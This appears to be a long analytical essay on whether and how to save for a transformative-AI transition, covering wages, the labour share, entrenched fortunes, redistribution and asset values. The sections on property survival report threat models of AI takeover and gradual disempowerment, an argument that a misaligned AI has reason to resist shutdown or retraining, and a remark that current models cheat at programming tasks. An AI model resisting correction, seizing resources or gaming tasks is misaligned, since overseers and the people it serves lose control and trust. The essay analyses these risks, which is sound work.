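In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise indefinitely if automation continues at a steady pace and harder tasks always remain. If machines can do everything within 5 or 20 years, the economy grows about ten times as fast as in the steady case, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another simulation, AI automates a large group of jobs at once and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

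The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages and just as pessimistic about labour's share. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and hospitality is probably supplementary. AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, though people may still work alongside it, and output then depends on a simple sum:

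output ≈ A × (compute + compute needed to replicate all human work)

A is what one unit of compute adds to output. Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so wages stop growing with the economy. If people do some supplementary work that isn't worth automating, the formula changes slightly, but their wages have the same ceiling. As compute expands without limit, labour's share of income approaches zero.

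Computing capacity could take a long time to match that of humans. Restrepo puts the world's compute at about 10^21 operations per second, and the equivalent of one human worker at between 10^15 and 10^18. On those estimates, compute would have to grow by a factor of between 8,000 and 8 million to match eight billion people. In Restrepo's model, the labour share is guaranteed to be below half only after that point, though it could fall much earlier.

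Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they always did, so the market must pay them at least that much to work elsewhere. The proof covers workers as a group, so people whose skills are no longer scarce can still face a sudden pay cut.

The proof also assumes that the old economy used only human labor. Real workers use land, energy and equipment, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for scarce inputs. This largely explains why Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result. In their model, workers need capital, and once machines can do every task, capital earns so much elsewhere that the zone could no longer afford its old equipment. They find that scarce minerals or other fixed resources make the outcome even worse, leading to stagnation and a wage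 collapse.

### Work that people want other people to do

This could change if customers insist on human providers. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services they wanted from a human, the labour share could not fall much below 10 percent, and those workers' pay would grow with the economy. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them would keep wages rising even when machines could do everything.

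Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if the alternative were good enough. Parents with a sick child would probably not refuse a far better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. This is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so for weddings, or for chess, where audiences still follow human players long after computers surpassed them. In those cases people are paying partly for the human, which more compute can't provide.

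Trammell and Patel point out that even if some human jobs survive, the economic importance of human work depends on whether people shift their spending towards human-made things as the machine-made versions become plentiful. If people regard the two as fairly good substitutes, human work will survive only as a small niche. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has yet lived with machine-made versions of most services.

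### The labour share in late 2026

Workers in US nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income.

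Most of the fall in the labour share happened too early for AI to explain it. The nonfarm labour share stayed near 63 percent through the late twentieth century and began a long decline in the early 2000s. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, found that it had dropped only 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. This recent decline took place within industries and resembled those in the recoveries of the 1980s and 1990s, when the labour share fell at first and rose again later.

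Other economists do think technology has helped reduce workers' share of income. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that it played some role across industries, with less evidence that firms gained more power over prices. But technology includes much more than AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

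Part of the decline may come from how statisticians measure it. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that total income should exclude customs duties and similar taxes, since neither workers nor owners receive them. Duties have risen sharply, and with them removed, Prakken finds no fall in the labour share between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. The Boston Fed economists say that the decline since the pandemic appears under several definitions, but they start from 2019, which may account for some of the difference.

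AI could also be lowering the labour share without replacing any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out housing and factories, which employ many more people for the same investment. This shift in investment would slow wage growth, but the effect could fade when the building boom ends, whereas automation would continue.

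Even if technology caused the whole fall in the labour share, the figures would not show that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has risen above one. The share can fall because capital has accumulated and replaces workers easily, or because machines have taken over some tasks while workers remain essential for the rest. Trammell and Patel's prediction requires the first explanation. A fall in real pay while output grew would be a clearer sign of the wage collapse that savers might want to insure against. That had not happened by the third quarter of 2026, when real hourly pay was up 0.7 percent on the year and output per hour was up 2.4 percent, according to the BLS.

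## Whether early owners stay on top

A rising capital share would make owners richer as a group, but it wouldn't determine who the owners will be in fifty years. Many people who expect transformative AI also expect entrenchment, in which people who are rich or powerful at the transition keep their relative position long afterwards. If they are right, a dollar saved before the transition raises a family's relative position far more than a dollar saved later. We assume for now that courts will keep protecting property.

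People who predict entrenchment may mean that today's large fortunes will still be large generations from now, that the ranking of people by wealth will stay fixed, or that people who start with nothing will never acquire much. One of these can be true without the others. For example, the same families could stay rich for centuries while overtaking one another.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises L Rudolf L's argument that the ranking of people by wealth will stop changing. Once jobs and start-ups no longer move anyone up, only investing is left, and everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AI and earns the same return. All fortunes therefore grow at the same rate, and the ratios between them never change. This works only if everyone also reinvests the same share of their returns, which people have never done.

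### When wages stop being a ladder

People without capital start to acquire it by saving from their wages. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Even a high rate of return doesn't help someone who has nothing to invest and no pay to save from.

Even if wages hold up, high returns make it harder to catch up with existing owners by saving from pay. At a return of 5 percent, someone who saves $10,000 of pay every year ends up, in the long run, as rich as someone who started with $200,000 invested and added nothing. At 30 percent, the same yearly saving matches a starting sum of only about $33,000. The worker may become very rich by today's standards, but will hardly gain on people who already owned capital when returns rose.

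People have also become rich by founding companies. Young firms that grew very fast created many of the largest new fortunes, so the gains have not all gone to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

They measure the possible effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Stock ownership is even more concentrated than wealth overall. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and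 the poorest half own 1 percent.

Poor countries could also lose their way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, largely by bringing modern equipment to workers who lacked it. If machines can operate without workers, a country's relative income will depend mostly on how much capital it starts with. In an interview with Patel, Trammell said that poor countries should therefore start buying stakes in the world's AI supply chains now, through state funds or subsidies to their citizens.

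### Better returns for large fortunes

Small differences in return become large differences in wealth over time. One unit invested at 7 percent grows to 29.5 in 50 years, while one invested at 5 percent grows to 11.5, so the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's grows by a factor of about 2.6. If the transition raised both returns sixfold, to 42 and 30 percent, the ratio would grow that much in only eleven years.

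Piketty found that among American universities between 1980 and 2010, larger endowments earned higher returns. He attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Both have fixed costs that a large fund can spread over more money, whereas a family with $20,000 cannot pay someone to examine a start-up's secret technology.

Trammell and Patel add that ordinary savers can't invest in many of the fastest-growing companies. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025. They link this rise to companies whose value lies more in ideas than in equipment. Outsiders find these ideas hard to assess, and the ideas lose value if the company explains them. Extreme inequality could strengthen the trend, because firms go public to reach more investors and would have little reason to do so if a few people held nearly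 all the money.

This is probably the weakest of the mechanisms. Trammell told Patel that private companies make up well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and that the leading AI laboratories would probably go public soon. Once a company goes public, ordinary pension funds can buy its shares, though its private backers have already collected the early growth. AI could also help small savers pool their money or value an unfamiliar company. As more investors compete, the extra return should shrink, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it will disappear.

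### Patient owners and careless heirs

Patience can have the same effect as a better return. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, people who live off capital spend a fixed share of it each year, equal to the rate at which they discount the future. If capital earns 6 percent, the wealth of an owner who discounts at 2 percent grows by about 4 percent a year, while that of an owner who discounts at 4 percent grows by about 2 percent. After 50 years, the ratio of the patient owner's wealth to the other's has again risen by a factor of about 2.6.

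The impatient owner still falls behind when returns fall. Albrecht argues that savers stop adding capital when the return no longer compensates them for waiting, but the most patient savers will stop last. If their saving pushes the return down to 3 percent, the patient owner in the example still gains about 1 percent a year, while the impatient one loses 1 percent.

The ranking of owners by wealth may not stay fixed, because the richest aren't always the most patient. A patient family with $10 million will eventually overtake a less patient one with $1 billion. With discount rates of 2 and 4 percent respectively, this would take nearly 240 years, too long to help anyone saving today. If the richer family's heirs spent a tenth of their capital each year, it would take under 60 years.

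Heirs have often squandered the fortunes they inherited, and foundations have given others away. Trammell calls such losses "dissipation shocks" and thinks they explain why people with an unlimited appetite for wealth have not already taken over the economy. Patel added that before index funds existed, even careful heirs struggled to keep up, because most growth came from a few companies they might not own.

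Automation could make losses of family fortunes rarer but harder to recover from. Today a family that wastes its fortune can start again from wages. Without wages, a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to respond with trusts that prevent descendants from spending quickly. Trammell also argued on Forethought's *ForeCast* in March 2026 that dynasties would become far more important. Charitable foundations could last too. American law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 30 percent could comply and still grow by about 25 percent a year.

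Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. In the same interview with Patel, he said that industrial magnates have usually wanted admiration and have bought things and built libraries to get it. Trammell replied that a few exceptions are enough, since people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and eventually own the most. He suggested they might keep accumulating for reasons such as competition for political or religious influence. His logic is sound, but it only shows that the largest owners in the distant future will be unusually patient, and they may not be the owners of 2026.

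Early owners will also need to take the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for the stake that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. For an even-money bet that wins 60 percent of the time, that stake is a fifth of one's wealth, which typically yields growth of 2 percent per round. Someone who stakes half will typically lose about 3 percent per round, despite the favourable odds. Trammell and Patel conclude that people who take too little or too much risk fall behind over time. They advise people far from the top to take unusual risks if they want a noticeable share of the world, but warn that most who try will go bust. A few newcomers could therefore still rise, mostly by luck.

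### When wealth buys power

All of this assumes that governments leave fortunes alone. In Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), Piketty pointed to institutions and political shocks. Although he is associated with the idea that wealth concentrates by itself, he wrote that the gap between the return on capital and economic growth was not his primary tool for forecasting inequality this century.

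Politics can break up fortunes or protect them, depending on whether the rich can turn money into power. They can where politicians need campaign funds or good press. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to improve their gadgets but now says that some have tilted elections, paid bribes for pardons or bought news outlets to spread their views. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes a legal version, in which the rich pay to get laws passed that move more wealth to them.

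Owners can also influence a government by threatening to invest elsewhere, and according to Trammell and Patel, high returns make this threat stronger. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, the amount there can double within about a decade if capital earns 5 percent, and within a year if it earns 100 percent. A country that attracted most of the world's capital this way might outgrow the others and become too strong for them to punish.

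Money buys much less from people who command force and don't need money. *Against the permanent underclass* cites Rome's senators, who subdued the citizens below them and then lost their position to the soldiers who protected them. Wealth is therefore most secure where officials are open to influence but still bound by law, and nobody knows whether such governments would survive the transition to transformative AI.

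### Proposals for sharing the gains

Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters stay in control, including taxes on extreme fortunes or outright confiscation. Growth would make this easier to fund. If output rose tenfold, a 10 percent tax would raise as much as the entire economy produces now. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get them to work.

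Albrecht warns that while people still work, taxing capital leaves them with less equipment and therefore lower wages. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that after full automation, the tax would reduce saving and slow growth for as long as it lasted. They favour taxing large inheritances, because people care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and about half of what people leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may no longer be dying by then. Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rule, which Mowshowitz thinks would cause enormous waste.

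How a government raises money is separate from how it hands the money out. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income.

| Proposal | What people get | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Private owners, whom voters can tax and regulate |
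| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can direct, shut down or destroy | Citizens, directly |

Universal basic services, such as free food and housing, differ mainly in restricting what people can consume.

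The case for giving people capital rests on the worry that a government that no longer needs workers could cut off their basic income. Citizens with kill switches could turn off machines, much as workers now go on strike. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large numbers of people who don't work, especially the elderly. That is somewhat reassuring, but today's pensioners have working children, have paid into the system, and vote in countries that still depend on workers.

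Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares themselves: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Imas worries mainly about which shares to choose, since today's leading AI company might end up worthless. Shares may also give their owners little influence, since some come without votes.

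*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* warns that people may sell the assets they are given. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The essay responds to a scenario in which people trade their claims to resources in space and the wealthy end up with whole galaxies. It proposes banning such sales, or leaving most of the resources to be allocated in later rounds, so that nobody's position at the transition is final. But if sales are legal, redistribution could reward people who saved beforehand, because they would have the money to buy claims from those who needed cash.

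### Saving when redistribution is likely

How much someone who expects redistribution should save depends on how much they would receive as well as how much they would lose. In the earlier example, a person with a salary of 100 saved 30, mainly because a collapse in wages might cut their income to 10 while investments grew fivefold. If a tax reduced that growth to twofold and the person got nothing back, they should still save about 29, because they would need the money so badly. If instead the government paid them 100 a year and didn't tax their savings, they should save 21. With both the tax and the payment, they should save 10.

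Promised payments therefore weaken the case for saving by more than expected taxes do, but only if the saver trusts the promise. If wages collapse and there is an even chance that the government either imposes the tax and makes the payment or does nothing, the person should save 24, which is most of the original amount. Without the tax, saving would remain worthwhile until the payment reached 500, five times the old salary.

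People who save to get ahead of others have more to fear from a strongly progressive tax than people who save for safety, because it would remove the lead they were trying to build. People who save for safety also have to consider when the money would arrive. Imas notes that universal basic capital would do little for a person who loses a job within six months, because the shares need time to produce returns. Trammell told Patel that if capital became productive enough to automate much of the work, a little saving would soon buy a lot, even without redistribution. Modest savers could then live well even if they never caught up with the people who started ahead.

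## Whether ownership survives the transition

The calculations so far mostly depend on courts still protecting property after the transition. A share is an entry in a register, and it has value only while managers pay dividends, courts act against managers who cheat, and police or soldiers enforce the courts' rulings. Savers are therefore betting that whoever has the power to ignore the register will choose to honor it.

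Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection to Trammell and Patel's forecast that early owners' fortunes could grow without limit is that it assumes ownership will survive. In *Dos Capital* he agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several premises that they leave unstated: that humanity survives; that people, not AI systems, go on holding most of the capital; that people keep making sensible investment decisions when machines think far better than they do; and that everyone respects private property indefinitely, even when one person owns a galaxy.

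Mowshowitz also sees a dilemma over whether to let AIs own property. If the law forbids it, AIs will find it hard to trade, and a property system that leaves out most economic activity may stop working. If the law allows it, AIs will be the best investors and end up with most of the capital. If people lose their wealth too slowly, he expects AIs to agree to take it while respecting one another's property, as stronger groups have often done to rich minorities with little power.

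The second half of the dilemma assumes that AIs invest for themselves. If an AI manages a pension fund, the gains belong to the pensioners, however capable it is. So whether owners keep their wealth depends largely on whether they can still dismiss an AI manager, and on who would stop one that kept the money.

### If AI systems take control

If AI systems took over, no human court could make them give anything back. *On owning galaxies*, an essay about people who expect to buy moons with their OpenAI shares, argues that property has always rested on force. Gold did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish, who had better weapons. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares making a legal claim against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to waving a note in crayon at the sea.

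That is convincing for a single AI that needs nobody, but less so for many AIs with different goals, which might need property law to deal with one another. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take all of it and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and investment would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) introduces Assadi as chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.

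AIs could respect one another's property and still exclude people, much as people sign contracts with each other and not with dogs. Assadi answers that "AIs against humans" would be an odd place to draw the line if AIs had spent years working alongside people in the same companies under the same law. Assadi accepts that this argument fails if one AI overtakes everyone or if AIs can coordinate perfectly. In January 2026 Assadi gave only a 5 to 10 percent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The argument offers less comfort to savers who expect AI to surpass every human expert within two or three years, because it relies on AIs and people working together for a long time.

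Small claims may be safer than large ones. Suppose people own 40 percent of all capital, and seizing it would destroy a tenth of the economy. The AIs would go from 60 percent of the old total to 90 percent, so they would gain. If people own only 2 percent, the AIs would go from 98 percent to 90, so they would lose. AIs gain from seizure only if it destroys a smaller share of the economy than people own. By this logic, the relative decline that Mowshowitz predicts would give the remaining human owners some protection. But the damage comes from other owners' fear of being next, so it would be close to zero if AIs were confident that only humans were at risk.

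In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their argument on trade instead of precedent. They model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's expects to be switched off or retrained, so it has a reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to act first. A treaty wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the breach. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations do. Both sides could then make billions of small bargains, and each could gain more from continuing to trade than from defeating the other.

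This works best for people who sell something that can't be taken from them. An AI could seize a data centre, but it would have to persuade people to help it. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour may stay valuable for longer than many expect. Someone saving in case their labour becomes worthless can't count on that. Assadi's argument is more useful to them because it applies even to people who live entirely on dividends.

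In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares people in a world with transformative AI to pensioners who retire to a foreign country. The pensioners need the locals to obey the law, even if the locals don't share their values or want their work, and they are safest if the locals use that same law among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings now could support many descendants, given secure property rights later. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because pensioners abroad also have a home government that might object if their hosts robbed them. A host country can also keep its property law intact while taxing foreigners until they can't afford to stay.

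Individual owners can do almost nothing to prepare for a takeover. No broker or country would be safer than another, and the only useful precaution is to make a takeover less likely.

### If a state or faction takes the property

Governments use the same police and courts to protect property and to confiscate it. They usually refrain from confiscation because they want people to keep investing, because officials own property too, and because soldiers and clerks may refuse to carry it out. AI could remove the third of these restraints. Trammell and Patel note that a ruling group with an obedient robotic army could put down revolts much more easily. Such a group could presumably also confiscate property more easily.

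Trammell and Patel still think ordinary people could keep some power. People matter to a government if production depends on them or if they can cause enough damage, and AI may give more people the ability to cause it. They compare power to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and now have to get at the gym. Citizens who lose the power that came with their jobs would have to build another kind deliberately. That might protect a large group that can organise, but it would do little for one saver whose account has been frozen.

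The best argument for legal continuity comes from a comment under *On owning galaxies*. Companies now train AI to follow a published specification, with instructions such as serving users and obeying national law. To make the AI serve one person instead, a chief executive would have to get the change past safety staff, shareholders and the government. The commenter thinks this would be hard to do secretly, since OpenAI's safety researchers have repeatedly quit and founded competitors. If AI goes on following its specification, governments and companies will keep most of their old rules through the transition, because the people in charge are rich under those rules and nobody will have much time to write new ones.

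Others replied that current models don't reliably follow their specifications, since they cheat at programming tasks, and that a company could turn its AI against outsiders even if its chief executive couldn't alone. Another reader pointed out that in *AI 2027*, the scenario the commenter had recommended, power ends up with a committee of officials and executives, not with shareholders. The commenter answered that such a committee might keep money and wealth for the same reasons governments do now.

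That committee would give up little by honouring small savers' claims, because small savers own so little of the stock market, but it would also lose little by ignoring them. It would have more to gain from seizing large fortunes, which also pose a greater threat to it. A commenter on *Dos Capital* argues that extreme inequality itself makes property insecure, because people with no stake in the existing order stop defending it.

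Owners have more options here than in an AI takeover. Trammell and Patel advise holding capital that can leave its country if there is a risk of a shock or tax there. This helps against one government, but not against several acting together. Where the claim is recorded also matters. Someone who owns foreign shares through a domestic broker has spread the business risk, but their own government can still order the broker to hand the shares over.

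Property in space would be harder to protect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that governments on Earth protect property largely by punishing violations afterwards. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not learn about it for millions of years.

### If people lose influence while the law stays the same

Owners could also lose out without any seizure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each one does roughly what its users ask:

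1. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, buying and striking. They also influence them simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. Once companies and governments no longer need people, they have less reason to give people what they want.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
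5. Eventually people can't direct resources or affect decisions, and perhaps can't even secure what they need to live.

They compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. Those states depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. That is reassuring for owners with connections, but a government would not need to buy the loyalty of someone with an ordinary pension.

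Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps on income from capital, while AI activity makes up a growing share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If an owner's wealth grew fivefold while food and energy became ten times as expensive, that wealth would buy only half as much food and energy as before, even if the courts had upheld all of the owner's property claims.

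*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) explains how the relative kind could come about. Owners could keep their share of a growing economy only by capturing all the gains from new kinds of business, which would mean charging every AI that used their capital the most it was willing to pay. Landlords could nearly do this with tenant farmers, because they knew what a field produced, but not with factory owners, who knew far more about factories than they did. Some of the gains therefore go to newcomers, who invest them and compete for the next round of gains.

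If newcomers take 1 percent of the original owners' share in each round, that share halves in 69 rounds. If they take 10 percent, it halves in about seven. But if the economy also doubles in each round, then after seven rounds at the 10 percent rate the original owners hold 48 percent of an economy 128 times as large, so they are about 61 times as rich. Beren accepts that people might live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero. The shrinking share should matter a great deal to someone saving to shape the future, but it matters to someone saving for security only if the loss of influence later leads to the loss of their legal protection.

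Owners might notice all this and stop it, since shareholders can vote to replace an AI manager that serves people badly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms that insist on human approval will lose to firms that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That may not hold, because people who still own the companies and elect the governments could slow that progress. They would have to act together, because a single owner who pulls out of AI companies gives up the returns to someone else. Owners as a group have good reason to support rules that keep people in charge, and to do so while governments still need their votes and taxes.

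### If owners can't follow what is happening

Even courts willing to protect owners can act only if someone notices a wrong and can prove it. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and Beren expects the gap to widen when AIs run companies in fast-changing industries that no investor understands. People could then keep legal title long after losing any practical control.

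Small investors could lose their money in ways that look legal. The main shareholders of an AI company might have another company they own buy out everyone else at a low price. Or a firm could hire its largest investors and pay them big salaries in place of dividends. Malicious software could also defraud small investors by showing them false share prices, along with invented news reports and videos to explain the crash, until they sold.

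Existing law gives some protection against this. Companies generally have to treat everyone who holds the same class of share alike, so a small saver benefits when a big pension fund sues. Ordinary investors have also done well for decades by buying a broad fund and leaving it alone, without understanding the companies they owned. Savers could protect themselves further by holding the same shares on the same terms as large institutions, trading rarely, and keeping records outside any one computer system. An AI adviser could also help if they could check whom it was working for. These losses would probably be partial and uneven, which makes this the least damaging of the four failures for someone deciding whether to save at all.

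### What happened to earlier fortunes

In past confiscations, people took property from other people, and the new rulers still needed workers and taxpayers. These cases are a better guide to what a government might do than to what AIs might.

What nobles lost in revolutionary France depended on what they owned and whether they fled. In 1793 the government abolished the remaining dues that peasants owed their lords, without compensation. It also confiscated the estates of nobles who had fled abroad, while many who stayed kept land. In 1825 the restored monarchy granted the exiles and their heirs about a billion francs in compensation, over 30 years after many of them had lost their estates. The money was of some use to their families, but it came too late for those who had needed it to live on. The confiscations also complicate the advice to move wealth abroad, since these nobles lost their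 estates because they left.

Assadi uses Russia to show that complex economies need property. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon allowed some private business again, but most of the factories didn't go back to their old owners. China's Communist government also took landlords' land around 1950, and didn't return it when it welcomed private business decades later. Rulers can learn that they need property rights and still give the property to someone else. This is a serious gap in the argument that AIs would leave existing owners alone because they need property law.

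Assadi's colonial examples include both owners who kept their property and owners who lost it. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and up to 1948. The United States drove the Cherokees from theirs despite its treaties with them, which Assadi considers a mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. Yet white Americans' titles to their own land stayed secure, and Mowshowitz expects AIs to follow the same pattern. Tasmania, where the technological gap was widest and the two sides shared no legal system, came closest to total expropriation. Assadi picked these cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often conquerors spare property.

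Landed families in the Industrial Revolution are a closer analogy for gradual decline. Beren points out that they began with most of the capital and control of the government, but became minor players within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Beren offers no figures, and the decline was relative. Some families grew far richer, such as the Grosvenors, whose fields became two of London's most expensive districts. The analogy is also limited because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were people, lived under the same law and often married into the old families.

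*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) uses a 1427 tax survey of Florence to estimate how much people with each surname earned and owned. It then tests how well those estimates predict the earnings and property of Florentine taxpayers with the same surnames in 2011. If people with one surname earned 10 percent more than people with another in 1427, people with the first surname earned about 0.4 percent more in 2011. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more than descendants of one at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12 percent.

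Any remaining gap is remarkable, because if each generation passed on half of its advantage, less than a millionth would be left after 20 generations. Surnames are an imperfect guide to ancestry, but Barone and Mocetti reassigned them at random as a check and confirmed that the real surnames carry a lot of information.

Still, a 12 percent advantage after six centuries doesn't show that the original fortunes survived. Part of what survived was access to good careers, since the same surnames recur among the city's lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths. Full automation would end that access. So although Florence is good evidence that family advantages can outlast political upheaval, it is weak evidence that a share portfolio would.

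### How much protection a saver needs

Even a modest chance that property will survive can justify saving. In the earlier example, a person earning 100 saved 30, mostly in case wages collapsed while investments grew fivefold. Suppose the owner might lose everything in that future, while the other futures stay the same.

| Chance that savings survive a wage collapse | Best amount to save |
|---|---|
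| 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 2% or less | 0 |

With an even chance of keeping their savings, the person still saves more than the 17 that someone certain of an ordinary future should save. With a one-in-four chance, they save less than 17, but still a substantial amount. These figures assume that any loss is total, but fraud or gradual dilution would usually leave something.

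The percentages are the chances of keeping property if wages have already collapsed. These are probably lower than the chances of keeping it in general, because governments would need workers less by then.

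## Which assets would keep their value

People own particular assets, such as a house, a pension fund or shares in certain companies, and the transition could enrich some of these owners and ruin others. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay argued that "capital" will therefore become a useless category. The commenter reasoned that the main divide today is between labour and capital because everyone finds good workers about equally hard to get. Once AI removes that difficulty, the commenter argued, value will move to the next bottleneck in production, and the kind of capital a person owns will matter instead. L Rudolf L replied that the commenter's examples, chip factories and power stations, are capital too. The commenter answered that ice cream trucks are also capital, but that owning one is different from owning a rare earth refinery.

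The two positions are compatible, because income can move from workers to owners as a group while most of it goes to a few owners. Suppose a chip and a kilowatt of power earn $2 an hour together and nothing apart. With 90 chips and 100 kilowatts, power suppliers compete for customers, so chip owners keep nearly all of the $2. With 110 chips, chip owners compete for power, so the suppliers keep nearly all of it. Real markets change less abruptly, because newer chips do more with the same power and companies sign long contracts.

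Something similar has happened with memory, which supplies AI chips with data. Its share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of figures from the research group Epoch AI. But high prices also give companies a reason to build more of whatever is scarce, and how long an asset stays valuable depends on how quickly they can build it.

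| Asset | What produces the income | How fast supply can grow | What could destroy the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rent for processing | Doubles in under a year | Better chips, a glut, lack of power |
| AI developers | Sales of access to models | Minutes to copy a model, months to build a rival | Cheaper rivals, dearer compute |
| Chip makers | Sales of chips few others can make | Years for a new factory | Rival designs, an end to the building boom |
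| Energy | Sales of electricity | Months to years | Plentiful new power, thriftier chips |
| Land and minerals | Rents and royalties | Hardly at all for land, years for a mine | Substitutes, taxes, seizure |
| Ordinary shares | Profits of existing companies | As fast as newcomers can compete | Newcomers, customers without wages |
| Bonds | Fixed payments | As fast as governments and companies borrow | Inflation, default |
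| Cash | Interest, if any | As fast as central banks choose | Inflation |
| A person's skills | Wages | Years to train a person, minutes to copy software | AI that does the job for less |

### Who owns compute and what it earns

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, mainly in chips it designed itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, though both reportedly want to own some.

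Renting compute is expensive. Epoch AI's figures put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue figures in Dina (2026), *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, imply that the company took in about $17 billion that quarter. These costs, which include the compute for developing new models, were therefore nearly 60% of revenue.

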